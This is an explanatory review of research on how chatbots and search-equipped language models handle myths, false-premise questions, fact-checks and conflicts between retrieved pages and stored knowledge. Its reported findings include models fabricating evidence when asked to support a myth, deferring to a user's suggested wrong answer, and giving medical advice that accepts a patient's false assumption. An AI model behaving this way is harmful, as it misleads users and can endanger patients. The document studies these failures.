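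Reputable sources can also come to repeat an invented claim. The researcher Osmanović Thunström told SEE Check, a network of fact-checking organisations, about a made-up disease that AI systems accepted as real. Other researchers then cited it in a medical paper. Anyone who searches for the disease can now find a scientific publication that mentions it, much as newspapers came to support the "Brazilian aardvark".

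### What happens after a fact-check appears

If missing refutations are the problem, publishing one should help. Full Fact began testing this in February 2026. Its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and asked again after the article appeared.

In the first five months, Full Fact listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Five of the later six are errors that persisted, and one is new. The new one came from Grok, which had falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, said the UK had lost its "moral compass". After the fact-check, Grok dropped that claim but denied that Mamdani was mayor.

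Other answers improved. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window later gave correct answers. Full Fact also asked about AI-generated images of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II Moon mission. Grok and one Gemini model used its fact-checks to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models still described an image as real.

Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its figures. It also had no comparison group of claims it hadn't checked. Some answers might have improved anyway, because other news coverage appeared or because chatbots' answers vary between attempts. Cases where a chatbot cited the new article are better evidence that the article improved the answer.

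Google objected that Full Fact used outdated models through a developer channel, and reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that many questions linked to social media posts instead of including the images or videos themselves. This matters because most of the recorded errors concerned pictures and videos, and a chatbot has little information for judging an image it can't see.

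*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues, compares claims with and without a fact-check. The researchers collected 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 false stories from eight known influence operations. The models rejected the stories in 81% of the answers and repeated them in 3%. The remaining 16% would have left a user unsure whether the story was true.

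When at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked a story, the models rejected it 93% of the time, compared with 76% for other stories. The fact-checks may not have caused the whole difference, since fact-checkers tend to choose stories that are spreading widely, and those may attract other critical coverage too. Some further evidence that fact-checks influenced the models comes from an analysis that Wack and colleagues describe as exploratory. When a correction had appeared early enough to be in a model's training text, the model tended to echo its particular vocabulary.

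If they are right, a fact-check can help in two ways. A chatbot can find it through search within days, as some did in Full Fact's test, and later models can learn from it in training. The main benefit in Wack and colleagues' results is a clearer answer, because the models seldom repeated the stories even without a fact-check. However, hedging isn't necessarily a fault when a model has no evidence about a claim, because it can accurately tell the user that it can't confirm the claim.

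### People who search, and warnings about thin results

Data voids can mislead people too. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality pages. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a data void may therefore mislead its user no more than a search engine would have.

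A list of links gives an attentive reader some clues about the quality of the sources. Guerra and colleagues mention one such clue, an odd mixture of blogs and fringe forums with no reputable source. When a chatbot turns the same pages into a few fluent paragraphs, the reader loses these clues unless the summary includes them.

Some search engines show a warning banner when good results are scarce. Alyukov and colleagues cite *Data voids and warning banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that search engines use these banners inconsistently. They propose that search engines also pass the warning to any chatbot that uses their results. This would give the model information that the pages don't contain, since five pages that agree look the same to it whether they are the best of thousands or the only five in existence. Alyukov and colleagues also suggest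 that search companies work with news organisations to fill data voids before anyone exploits them. So far, researchers know little about whether chatbots receive such warnings or how they use them.

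## What changes when the question itself assumes the myth?

A model can answer "Do people use only 10% of their brains?" with a simple no. "Why do people use only 10% of their brains?" is harder because the premise is false, so there is no reason to give. To answer truthfully, the model has to reject the premise, which the user has not asked it to check.

People can ask about most myths neutrally or in a way that assumes the myth is true. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) contrasts asking what happens if you eat watermelon seeds with asking why it is harmful to eat them. The correct answer, that the seeds pass through the digestive system, fits only the neutral question because the other assumes they cause harm.

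A question's wording affects the answers even when models don't search. *PhantomBench* tested six small open models on terms and names that do not exist. The models treated them as real in 16.2% of answers when asked whether the term or name existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models, also without search, on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They asked about each claim in five ways, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true. The more strongly the user assumed a false claim, the more often models agreed with it. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did somewhat better than the same models with reasoning turned off. They still left 26–42% of false claims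 unchallenged on average, and 37–70% when the user demanded an article. The researchers also read 240 wrong answers from two of the models. About 12% of these included made-up evidence, almost always when the user had requested an article. A request for evidence of a myth can therefore lead a model to invent evidence as well as repeat the myth.

### How the premise gets into the search

If a teacher asks for exercises to unlock the idle 90% of students' brains, a model that searches for them is likely to find pages that sell brain training. Those pages seem to confirm that such exercises exist, so the model can answer by simply listing them.

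An answer can leave a question's false premise uncorrected even if no retrieved page states that premise. Suppose a teacher asks how to help students use the idle 90% of their brains, and one retrieved page describes memory exercises that really do help students learn vocabulary. If the model recommends the exercises without correcting the premise, the advice may be sound, but the teacher will take it as a way to reach the idle 90%.

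Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tracked how a user's mistaken belief affects each stage of a search. They wrote 200 small collections of fictional documents, each with a question such as who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Each collection was balanced between documents supporting the right answer and documents supporting a wrong one. In one version the user only asked the question. In another, the user also suggested the wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. The model could search or open a document up to eight times in total.

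The wrong suggestion affected different models at different stages. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, documents supporting the right answer appeared in the search results 55.5 percentage points less often, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the drops were 41 and 42 points, respectively. Qwen3-Next usually still found the right documents but often didn't open them, and its accuracy fell by 34 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened them, but their accuracy still fell by between 15 and 22 points. The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

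Part of the effect on Luna arose because it tended to include the user's suggested name in its searches, and the keyword search then favoured documents containing that name. A commercial engine that relies less on exact words might reduce the problem. But the problem could be worse when someone asks why a myth is true, because they haven't asked for a check as these users had.

Xiao and Yu also told the models to search for evidence against their leading answer. This improved GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points and Qwen3-Next's by 23. MiniMax opened the right documents more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points, so finding the refutation does not always lead to a correct answer.

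### How often models notice a false premise

For a benchmark called CREPE, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected questions from an online forum and found that 25% contained a false premise. One asks how power plants store electric current, which they do not do. The systems they tested were moderately good at identifying what a question assumed but struggled to tell whether the assumption was true. Yu and colleagues attribute this largely to the difficulty of retrieving relevant evidence. That makes sense for the power plant question, since few writers have reason to point out that plants don't store current.

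A year later, *FreshLLMs* (2023) tested models with 770 million to 540 billion parameters on FreshQA, a set of questions that includes both recent facts and false premises. Without search, the models did poorly on both. Outdated training data explains their errors on recent facts, but not their errors on false premises.

Asking a model whether a question is sound has not reliably exposed false premises. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) asked five models to judge 500 sound questions and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE. Given one question of each kind, the models' judgements would have identified the false-premise question between 43% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Signals from inside the models did better than anything in their written answers.

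The false premise is harder to find when it takes several steps to reach. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 such questions about seven countries and ten subjects. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the 125 kg freestyle event at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Nemati first carried it in Rio in 2016, but no Iranian won that event. Each question has three plausible wrong answers and the option "I do not know", which counts as correct.

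Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best, choosing that option 46% of the time, but four of the six models chose it less often than the 25% expected from guessing. When a model chose it, Shafiei and colleagues asked whether the reason was a lack of knowledge or something false in the question. The best score here was only 26%. They ran these tests in February 2025 without search, so the scores are a poor guide to current chatbots.

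Newer models do better but still miss many false premises. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) includes 350 false-premise questions about quantum computing. One assumes that Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring numbers, can solve a much wider class of hard problems. Claude Opus 4.5 handled 65.7% of these questions correctly and GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9%. Both scored about 80% on ordinary open-ended questions.

### Correcting the premise and answering anyway

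A model can point out a false premise and still give advice that depends on it. To study this in medicine, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called MedRedFlag from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. They used GPT-5 to find 1,103 exchanges in which the clinician had corrected the patient's assumption and answered a different question. They then asked five models 100 of the patients' questions.

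In one example, a 67-year-old who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. A foot infection can be dangerous for someone with diabetes, so the patient needs to see a doctor immediately. GPT-5 warned the patient not to try removing the splinter if the toe was red, then explained how to do it.

GPT-5 addressed at least one false assumption in 88 of the 100 answers but gave advice that accepted a false assumption in 73, so at least 61 answers did both. Across the five models, 50–88% of answers addressed a false assumption and 60–80% gave advice that accepted one. Even after Sambara and colleagues gave the models a list of the patient's false assumptions, GPT-5 accepted one in 60% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%. The problem therefore comes partly from failing to notice false assumptions and partly from the models' tendency to supply whatever the user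 requested.

*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with practical questions, such as how to drive in a screw with a hammer. On questions from programming and other advice forums, models identified the misconception at most 60–63% of the time, compared with 79–90% for the human answers. That comparison favours people because the researchers selected discussions in which someone had already pointed out this kind of mistake.

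### The same models with and without retrieval

In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 automatically generated questions, about 200 of which had a false premise. They created the false premises by changing details such as names or dates in true statements. Each model answered the questions once from memory and once with five retrieved documents, drawn from sources that Wikipedia cites. The instructions encouraged the models to reply "False premise question" where appropriate.

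| Model | False premise, closed-book | False premise, with retrieval | Ordinary one-step question, closed-book | Ordinary one-step question, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 50.5% | 39.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 35% | 12.9% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 2.8% | 28.3% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10% | 1.5% | 11.1% | 80.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.5% | 14.5% | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 22.8% | 10.9% | 78.5% |
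| Llama-4-Scout | 31% | 20.5% | 7.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 5% | 13.1% | 75.2% |

Retrieval greatly improved every model's answers to ordinary questions, but only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini became much better at spotting false premises, and four models became worse at it. The high closed-book scores for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Scout are misleading because, as Do and colleagues point out, these models tended to say that any question contained a false premise.

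Retrieval may have made some models worse because a document can match a question in everything except one date. The document then supplies an answer that looks right, and the model may fail to detect the mismatch. A careful reader could still find the error, because the retrieved document usually contains the correct name or date. When the question assumes a popular myth, such as one about unlocking the brain, the retrieved page may contain the same error.

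Retrieval had mixed effects in MedRedFlag too. With five passages from a medical collection, GPT-5 addressed false assumptions less often (75% of answers instead of 88%), but it also accommodated them slightly less often (67% instead of 73%). Both rates fell for all five models. Answers that keep to the retrieved passages may include less about the patient's particular situation. Because the passages came from medical sources rather than the open web, the test doesn't measure what happens when the pages repeat the patient's misconception.

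Another approach is to use retrieval to check the premise before answering. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) reports that this raised detection of false premises in multi-step questions from 68.7% to 79.3%, and to 95.2% with a more specialised retrieval method. For the teacher's question, the model would first look up whether students use only 10% of their brains. It could answer no to that question, although the check is only as reliable as the pages it finds.

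### True sentences that support a misconception

An answer can reinforce a false premise even if every sentence in it is true and has a citation. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, based on 178 searches they ran on Google's AI summaries and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

Some of the searches concerned 13 diagnoses that medical experts dispute. When the search was just the name of the condition, Google and Perplexity always mentioned the dispute. When the search was for the condition's symptoms, which assumes that the condition exists, Google mentioned the dispute in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%. The other answers could leave a patient believing that the diagnosis was well established, even if they listed the claimed symptoms accurately. Some of them left out the controversy even though the pages they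 cited discussed it.

Wong and colleagues also asked Google and Perplexity why each of 28 medical procedures was safe and why it was dangerous, then compared the pages cited in the two answers. On average, about 16% of all the pages cited appeared in both answers for Google, and 31% for Perplexity. Any change of wording will alter the results somewhat, but even when both answers cited the same page, they used very different parts of it. As with Google's conflicting snippets, a balanced page about double mastectomy, the removal of both breasts, could support either answer.

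These results seem to conflict with Hu and colleagues' audit of pregnancy and baby-care questions, which found no significant link between the slant of a question and the slant of Google's summary. The type of question may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues asked whether something was safe or unsafe, and "no" is a possible answer to either question, while Wong and colleagues asked why something was safe or dangerous. The two teams also covered different topics, so this explanation remains untested.

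Leaving out a qualification can have a similar effect. In response to a search about whether to get a double mastectomy, one answer said that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning. It omitted the cited source's point that the operation prevents no more cancer than less extensive surgery, except in high-risk patients with particular genetic mutations. Even if the answer described patients' motives accurately, a patient who already believed that removing more tissue is safer would find support for that belief in it.

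Wong and colleagues consider the objection that a service should return what the user asked for. Someone who searches for a procedure's complications may already know its benefits, and extra information can be patronising. They reply that people tend to look for information that confirms their beliefs, and that good health literacy doesn't fully prevent this. The objection is also weaker for a disputed diagnosis, because one sentence would be enough to tell the patient about the dispute. Both services have changed since the study, so its percentages may no longer hold.

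### The cost of challenging sound questions

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (August 2026), Wang, Shwartz and Gonen reported that making models more suspicious of false premises tends to worsen their answers to ordinary questions. They compared plain answering with several methods for catching false premises, using four benchmarks and models from five families. Methods that did better on false-premise questions generally did worse on questions with sound premises, because they also "corrected" true claims.

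Wang and colleagues traced the problem to fact-checking. Many of the methods list a question's assumptions and check each one, but the checker tends to reject whatever it can't confirm. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93% of false assumptions without any documents but accepted only 33% of true ones. Web search did little to fix this, changing the figures to 96% and 31%. The model accepted more true assumptions on questions with changed names, but search again did little, raising acceptance from 74% to 76%.

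False alarms matter a great deal because most questions are sound. Suppose 5 out of 100 questions have a false premise, and a checker catches 90% of these but also wrongly challenges 10% of the sound questions. It will make

5 × 0.9 = 4.5 correct challenges and 95 × 0.1 = 9.5 wrong ones.

Suppose a system challenges 90% of questions with a false premise and wrongly challenges 10% of the rest. If 5% of questions have a false premise, about two-thirds of its challenges would be mistaken. If 10% do, correct and mistaken challenges would be equally common. At the 25% rate in CREPE, the system would make 22.5 correct challenges and 7.5 mistaken ones per 100 questions.

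Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, to estimate how often real questions have a false premise. About 13 did. When they weighted the results to match that share, plain answering performed best overall. The sample is small, however, and they expect false premises to be more common in fields such as medicine and law, where users often lack the relevant knowledge.

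Their overall score also gives a needless challenge the same weight as a missed false premise. That may be reasonable for trivia but not for the patient with the splinter. Suppose that, in the example with 5 false premises, the model would have missed all of them without the checker. The checker then prevents 4.5 misses but adds 9.5 needless challenges, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a needless challenge. A model could make needless challenges less harmful by stating its doubt and then answering anyway, but that is also how GPT-5 ended up giving a patient with diabetes instructions for removing a splinter.

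## When a retrieved page contradicts what the model believes, which wins?

A model may answer from memory that people use 10% of their brains, then retrieve a page explaining that they use virtually all of them. Researchers call it a context-memory conflict when a retrieved document contradicts the parametric answer, the one stored in the model's weights. In most experiments, the model follows the document. This helps when the document is right, but a page repeating a myth can also displace a correct answer. Early research suggested that models favored their stored answers, and they do still keep wrong ones under some conditions. One such condition is that the retrieved page mentions the wrong answer, which a debunking page always does because it has to state the myth.

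### How researchers test a conflict

The basic test is to ask a model the same question with and without a document. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) write f(q) for the model's closed-book answer to a question q, which they treat as its parametric answer, and f(q, c) for its answer when a document c is in the input.

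One test question is which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873. The model's closed-book answer is malaria, but the document gives the correct answer, cholera. If the model answers cholera when given the document, it has made a correct update. If it still answers malaria, it has retained its parametric answer. Any other wrong answer, such as typhoid, is an incorrect update.

Researchers can also run the test with a false document and a model whose closed-book answer is correct. The model should then keep its answer. Much of the early work used this version, so some of the "stubbornness" it found would have helped a real user.

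### From swapped names to invented passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created false documents by replacing the answer in real passages with another name. One altered passage said the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

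Their main model was T5, an early Google model they trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They looked only at questions it had answered correctly with the original passage. After the swap, a version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, kept the original answer up to 20% of the time. A version trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Both rates were highest for questions that matched or resembled those in the training data. Larger versions of T5 kept the memorised answer more often than smaller ones. Training on passages with swapped names almost eliminated the problem.

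Swapping a name leaves clues, however. If a passage calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument, a reader has good reason to suspect a mistake. Xie, Zhang and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write an entire new passage for each false answer (*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, 2023). One passage describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and adds a royal palace and a government website as supporting details.

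These passages were much more persuasive. Xie and colleagues gave eight models a choice between the stored answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain". The models answered simple questions about people, places and works with two such passages as the only evidence. Excluding "uncertain" responses, ChatGPT picked its stored answer in 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9%. The researchers read 50 of the cases in which models kept their stored answers, and most involved common sense that is hard to override or a passage that did not directly contradict the stored answer.

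Models were much less likely to change their answers when they also received a passage that agreed with them. Given one passage supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 kept that answer about 65% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. This is worrying for famous myths because a search on a popular subject is likely to return at least one page that repeats the error.

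### Wrong answers and real documents

Kortukov and colleagues tested the case retrieval is meant for, where the model is wrong and a real document is right. They used six question-answering datasets that pair each question with a document containing the answer, so the search step could not fail. They then removed questions the model already answered correctly, along with cases where its answer was compatible with the document, such as when it was only too broad.

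The three models in the main results, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. The table gives the figures for two of them. Its last two columns show how many percentage points more likely each model was to keep its wrong answer if that answer also appeared in the document.

| Dataset | Wrong answer kept, Llama 2 7B | Wrong answer kept, Mixtral | Increase if it appears in the document, Llama 2 7B | Increase if it appears in the document, Mixtral |
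|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4% | 1.7% | +8.8 | +10.0 |
| SQuAD | 0.4% | 0.1% | +4.0 | +2.1 |
| NewsQA | 0.8% | 0.5% | +4.8 | +3.3 |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% | 6.2% | +8.7 | +5.9 |
| SearchQA | 2.2% | 3.4% | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% | 1.2% | +10.7 | +6.0 |

The models made correct updates about 77% of the time and incorrect updates about 21% of the time. The second figure overstates the models' errors. Kortukov and colleagues read 100 of Mixtral's incorrect updates on Natural Questions and found that 42 were only in the wrong format and another 23 were correct answers missing from the dataset. In 12 cases, the model had misread a table.

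Scoring rules also affect how often a model appears to keep a wrong answer. Many studies require an exact match with the expected answer, which would count "Napoleon's" as wrong if the dataset has "Napoleon". A model that answers "Napoleon's" both before and after reading the document would then appear to have kept an error. When Kortukov and colleagues dropped their filtering and scored by exact match, the share of answers that Llama 2 7B seemed to retain rose to between 2.1% and 9.2%.

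### Parametric bias

In the few cases where a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared in the document. For example, one question asks who the main performer was at the Super Bowl halftime show. According to the document, Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model had answered Beyoncé from memory and gave the same answer after reading the document.

Llama 2 7B's own wrong answer appeared in the document in 32% to 88% of the retained cases, depending on the dataset, but in only 5% to 28% of all cases. Kortukov and colleagues named this effect parametric bias, meaning that a model is more likely to misread a correct document that also contains the model's own wrong answer.

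The increases in the table are large compared with the starting rates. On Natural Questions, the figures for Llama 2 7B imply that it kept its wrong answer about 0.6% of the time when the document did not contain that answer. Even when the document did contain it, the model kept it only about 9.4% of the time and abandoned it in the remaining cases.

A document that mentions the wrong answer may be harder to read, since Beyoncé really did perform. Kortukov and colleagues therefore changed the documents in two experiments.

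Kortukov and colleagues masked the wrong answer by replacing its first word or word fragment with a space. The share of retained answers fell, for example from 2.2% to 0.7% on SearchQA with Llama 2 7B. But the share of correct updates barely changed, so the model had mostly swapped one wrong answer for another. They conclude that weak reading ability explains some of the failures.

The researchers then added the model's own wrong answer after the documents, labeled "Unrelated text", which a human reader would ignore. Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in 12.5% of cases on Natural Questions, up from 1.4%, and in 12.0% on SQuAD, up from 0.4%. The prompts told the model to take its answer from the context, so it might have picked any name of the right kind that appeared there. Repeating the test with a wrong answer the model had never given would show how much of the rise came from its stored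 answer.

Using a larger model or training it further reduced the effect but did not remove it. The added text raised the retention rate by an average of 7.9 percentage points for Llama 2 7B, 4.8 points for the 70B version, and 4.3 points for a 7B version trained further on each dataset. Putting worked examples in the prompt did not help. GPT-3.5 was more susceptible than the open models on some questions. On TriviaQA, it kept 12% of its wrong answers and was 21.4 points more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared in the document.

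### What this implies for debunking pages

What follows is an inference from the results of Kortukov and colleagues, who did not study myths. If the model's closed-book answer is the myth, a page debunking it always contains that wrong answer, which is the condition for parametric bias. Pages for other questions contain the model's answer less often. On questions whose answers change over time, Kortukov and colleagues found the model's stored answer, right or wrong, on the source page 23% to 33% of the time.

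In the running example, q is "What percentage of their brains do people use?" and f(q) is "10%". The retrieved passage c might read: "It is a myth that we use only 10% of our brains. Virtually all of the brain is active almost all the time." The question asks for a percentage, but the only one in the passage is wrong. The model would update correctly by answering "virtually all", but it could instead repeat "10%" or update incorrectly to "90%".

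If the Natural Questions rates for Llama 2 7B carried over, about nine in 100 such answers would still contain the myth after the model read a page debunking it. Fewer than one in 100 would if the page gave the right answer without mentioning the myth.

The true figure could be lower, because a debunking page explicitly rejects the myth, which should make it easier to read correctly than the Super Bowl article, which never denies that Beyoncé headlined. It could also be higher, because a debunking page presents the myth as a possible answer to the user's exact question, while Beyoncé appears in the article only as a guest.

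Masking would not help here because the first sentence of the passage makes no sense without "10%". Writers could avoid the problem by stating the fact without the myth, but their pages would then match fewer of the words people search for.

### Tests with fact-checks and denials

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) ran the closest thing to a direct test in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They took 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed and matched them with web extracts, making 5,490 pairs. For each claim, one extract was the fact-checker's own summary and the others came from Google and Bing results. Human annotators recorded whether each extract supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to decide.

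The researchers then asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, whether each claim was true, with and without the extract. The possible answers were "True", "False" and "None". When an extract made an answer more probable, they measured the change as

(P(with extract) − P(without)) / (1 − P(without)),

which is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. For example, if a refuting extract raises the probability of "False" from 0.2 to 0.6, the result is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. They measured decreases as a share of the original probability. The final score averages the changes for all three answers, counting each as positive if it went in the direction that the extract supported and negative if it didn't. It runs from −1 to 1.

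On two older datasets with artificial passages, refuting text often moved the models toward the claim it refuted. Hagström and colleagues call this context repulsion, and they rarely saw it with real web text. Both models followed refuting text more closely when it came from a fact-checking site, which the researchers suggest is because fact-checkers write assertively and address the claim directly. Long refuting extracts had less influence on Llama than short ones.

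These results make it unlikely that debunking pages generally backfire. They don't rule out parametric bias, though, because the claim was in the prompt whether or not the model saw an extract, so the test can't isolate the effect of a page that repeats the myth. A fact-checker's summary is also easier to follow than a magazine article that spends several paragraphs on the history of an idea before refuting it. The reported links between types of text and the models' responses are correlations.

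The improvement that Koopman and Zuccon saw in most of their models after retrieval is also mildly reassuring.

*CANDY* (2025), a benchmark for checking Chinese misinformation, identifies 362 errors in which a model's explanation was inconsistent with the context, and attributes more than 60% of them to misread qualifiers, negations and other subtle wording. That is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how often models misread such wording. The finding is still a reason for caution, because a sentence that denies the brain myth can differ from one that repeats it only by the words "it is a myth that".

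None of these studies ran a direct test, which would start with questions that the model answers with the myth without retrieval. It would then supply the same correction in two versions, one that mentions the myth and one that doesn't.

### Confidence and implausible corrections

A model should give up a low-confidence answer more readily than a high-confidence one. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, do this. Its 1,294 questions cover subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, and each comes with a document containing the answer. The researchers altered these documents by varying amounts and measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its closed-book answer.

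For every 10-percentage-point rise in a model's confidence in its own answer, the rate at which it preferred the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. At the steepest rate, a model that was 90% confident would follow the document 18 points less often than one that was 50% confident. This effect is moderate, and confident models still follow the document in many cases.

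In this test, models erred more often by trusting a wrong document than by keeping a wrong stored answer. When only the document was right, the six models kept their stored answer 4% to 7% of the time. When only the stored answer was right, GPT-4o followed the false document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31% of the time. Wu and colleagues deliberately included many false documents, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a real search would mislead a model.

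Models were also less likely to adopt a document's value when it was far from their own answer. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted 30 mg from the correct document and 45 mg from an altered one, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

This caution helps a model reject absurd errors, but it could also lead the model to reject the correction of a myth. For example, a model that is confident that people use only 10% of their brains may reject the correct figure, virtually all of it, because it is about ten times as large. However, a good debunking page also gives reasons, which may make the correction easier to accept, while the ClashEval documents changed only the answer.

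Wu and colleagues tried to improve the results by comparing a model's confidence with and without the document. They used the closed-book answer when its confidence ranked higher relative to the model's usual levels. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate of choosing a wrong stored answer over a correct document also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. The method would probably do worse on popular myths, because a model that has seen an error thousands of times may be very confident in it.

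### Do strong beliefs still override corrections?

The retrieved page usually wins. A current model given one clear document will nearly always follow it, even when it contradicts a well-known fact. The model's stored answer has more influence if the model has already stated it in the conversation, and an agent that runs its own searches may never read the page that contradicts it.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 simple factual questions, adding a sentence that gave a different answer, usually a false one. When this sentence came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted its answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Llama 4 Maverick was the main exception, at 72% for the best-known subjects.

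Claude's overall rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0% when the model had already answered the question and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. The subject's fame now made a difference for Claude, which switched 95.3% of the time on subjects with few Wikipedia readers and 71.7% on those with many. DeepSeek V3 switched only 43.4% of the time on the best-known subjects, while Gemini's rate hardly varied with fame.

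A user who challenges a chatbot's answer creates much the same situation. If the chatbot has just told a teacher that people use only 10% of their brains, a page the teacher pastes in to correct it may have less effect than it would have had at the start of the conversation.

When the prompt included its earlier answer, Llama also switched more often if that answer was wrong (83.0% of cases) than if it was right (56.6%). The other four models showed no reliable difference. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that a model gets a fact right because its training text covered it well, and such answers are harder to change. For a popular myth, the training text may have covered the wrong answer well, so an imitative falsehood could be as hard to correct as a famous fact. The experiment did not include any imitative falsehoods.

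A subject's popularity may not be the best predictor of whether a document changes a model's answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are least likely to change the answer on facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that this matters more than popularity. Jeripity Venkata found the reverse: popularity mattered, and the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry added nothing. But that study used mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film. The truth about the brain is also stable, but the web contains both the myth and its denial, so it resembles a disputed fact in a model's training text.

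The instructions mattered more than anything else in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. All five models followed the document every time when told to use nothing else. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%. The second instruction would protect a model from a page that repeats the brain myth if the model's stored answer is correct, but would lead it to reject a correction if its stored answer is the myth.

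Models can also ignore evidence in more complex tasks. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested AI agents on biological data altered to reverse the original finding. The agents followed the altered data in 58% of runs. This rose to 93% when the researchers hid the gene names, which had let the agents draw on what they already knew. Hiding the names also removed other clues, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

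### When the model has to find the correction itself

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested open models on difficult research questions that the models had answered incorrectly without documents. They inserted each model's wrong answer into the conversation as the model's previous message, then supplied passages containing the right answer. When that message read "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano was 16.1 points less accurate than when it received the same passages with no earlier message.

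User pressure lowered accuracy more, by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, when the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation. When gpt-oss stopped giving a correct answer, it more often declined to answer than repeated the error, and declining is less harmful.

Passages that were on topic but lacked the answer did little to correct a mistake. After a confident wrong statement, 82% of the definite answers across the four models repeated it. A page that discusses the brain without mentioning how much of it people use might do similarly little to correct the myth that they use only 10%.

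Pagadala and colleagues also let Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 run their own searches on about 25 questions. The models often didn't open the page with the answer, even when the researchers placed it at the top of the results. Without opening it, they saw only its title and a 500-character preview, which in a debunking article might end before the refutation.

Putting the decisive passage directly into the input worked much better. Compared with an uninformative passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. Nemotron still used up all its searches without answering in 19 of 51 attempts, despite having the passage from the start. *EchoSpec* (2026) also identifies failure to find the evidence as the main problem. Its search agents usually resisted a repeated claim once they had retrieved the primary evidence, and usually accepted it when they hadn't.

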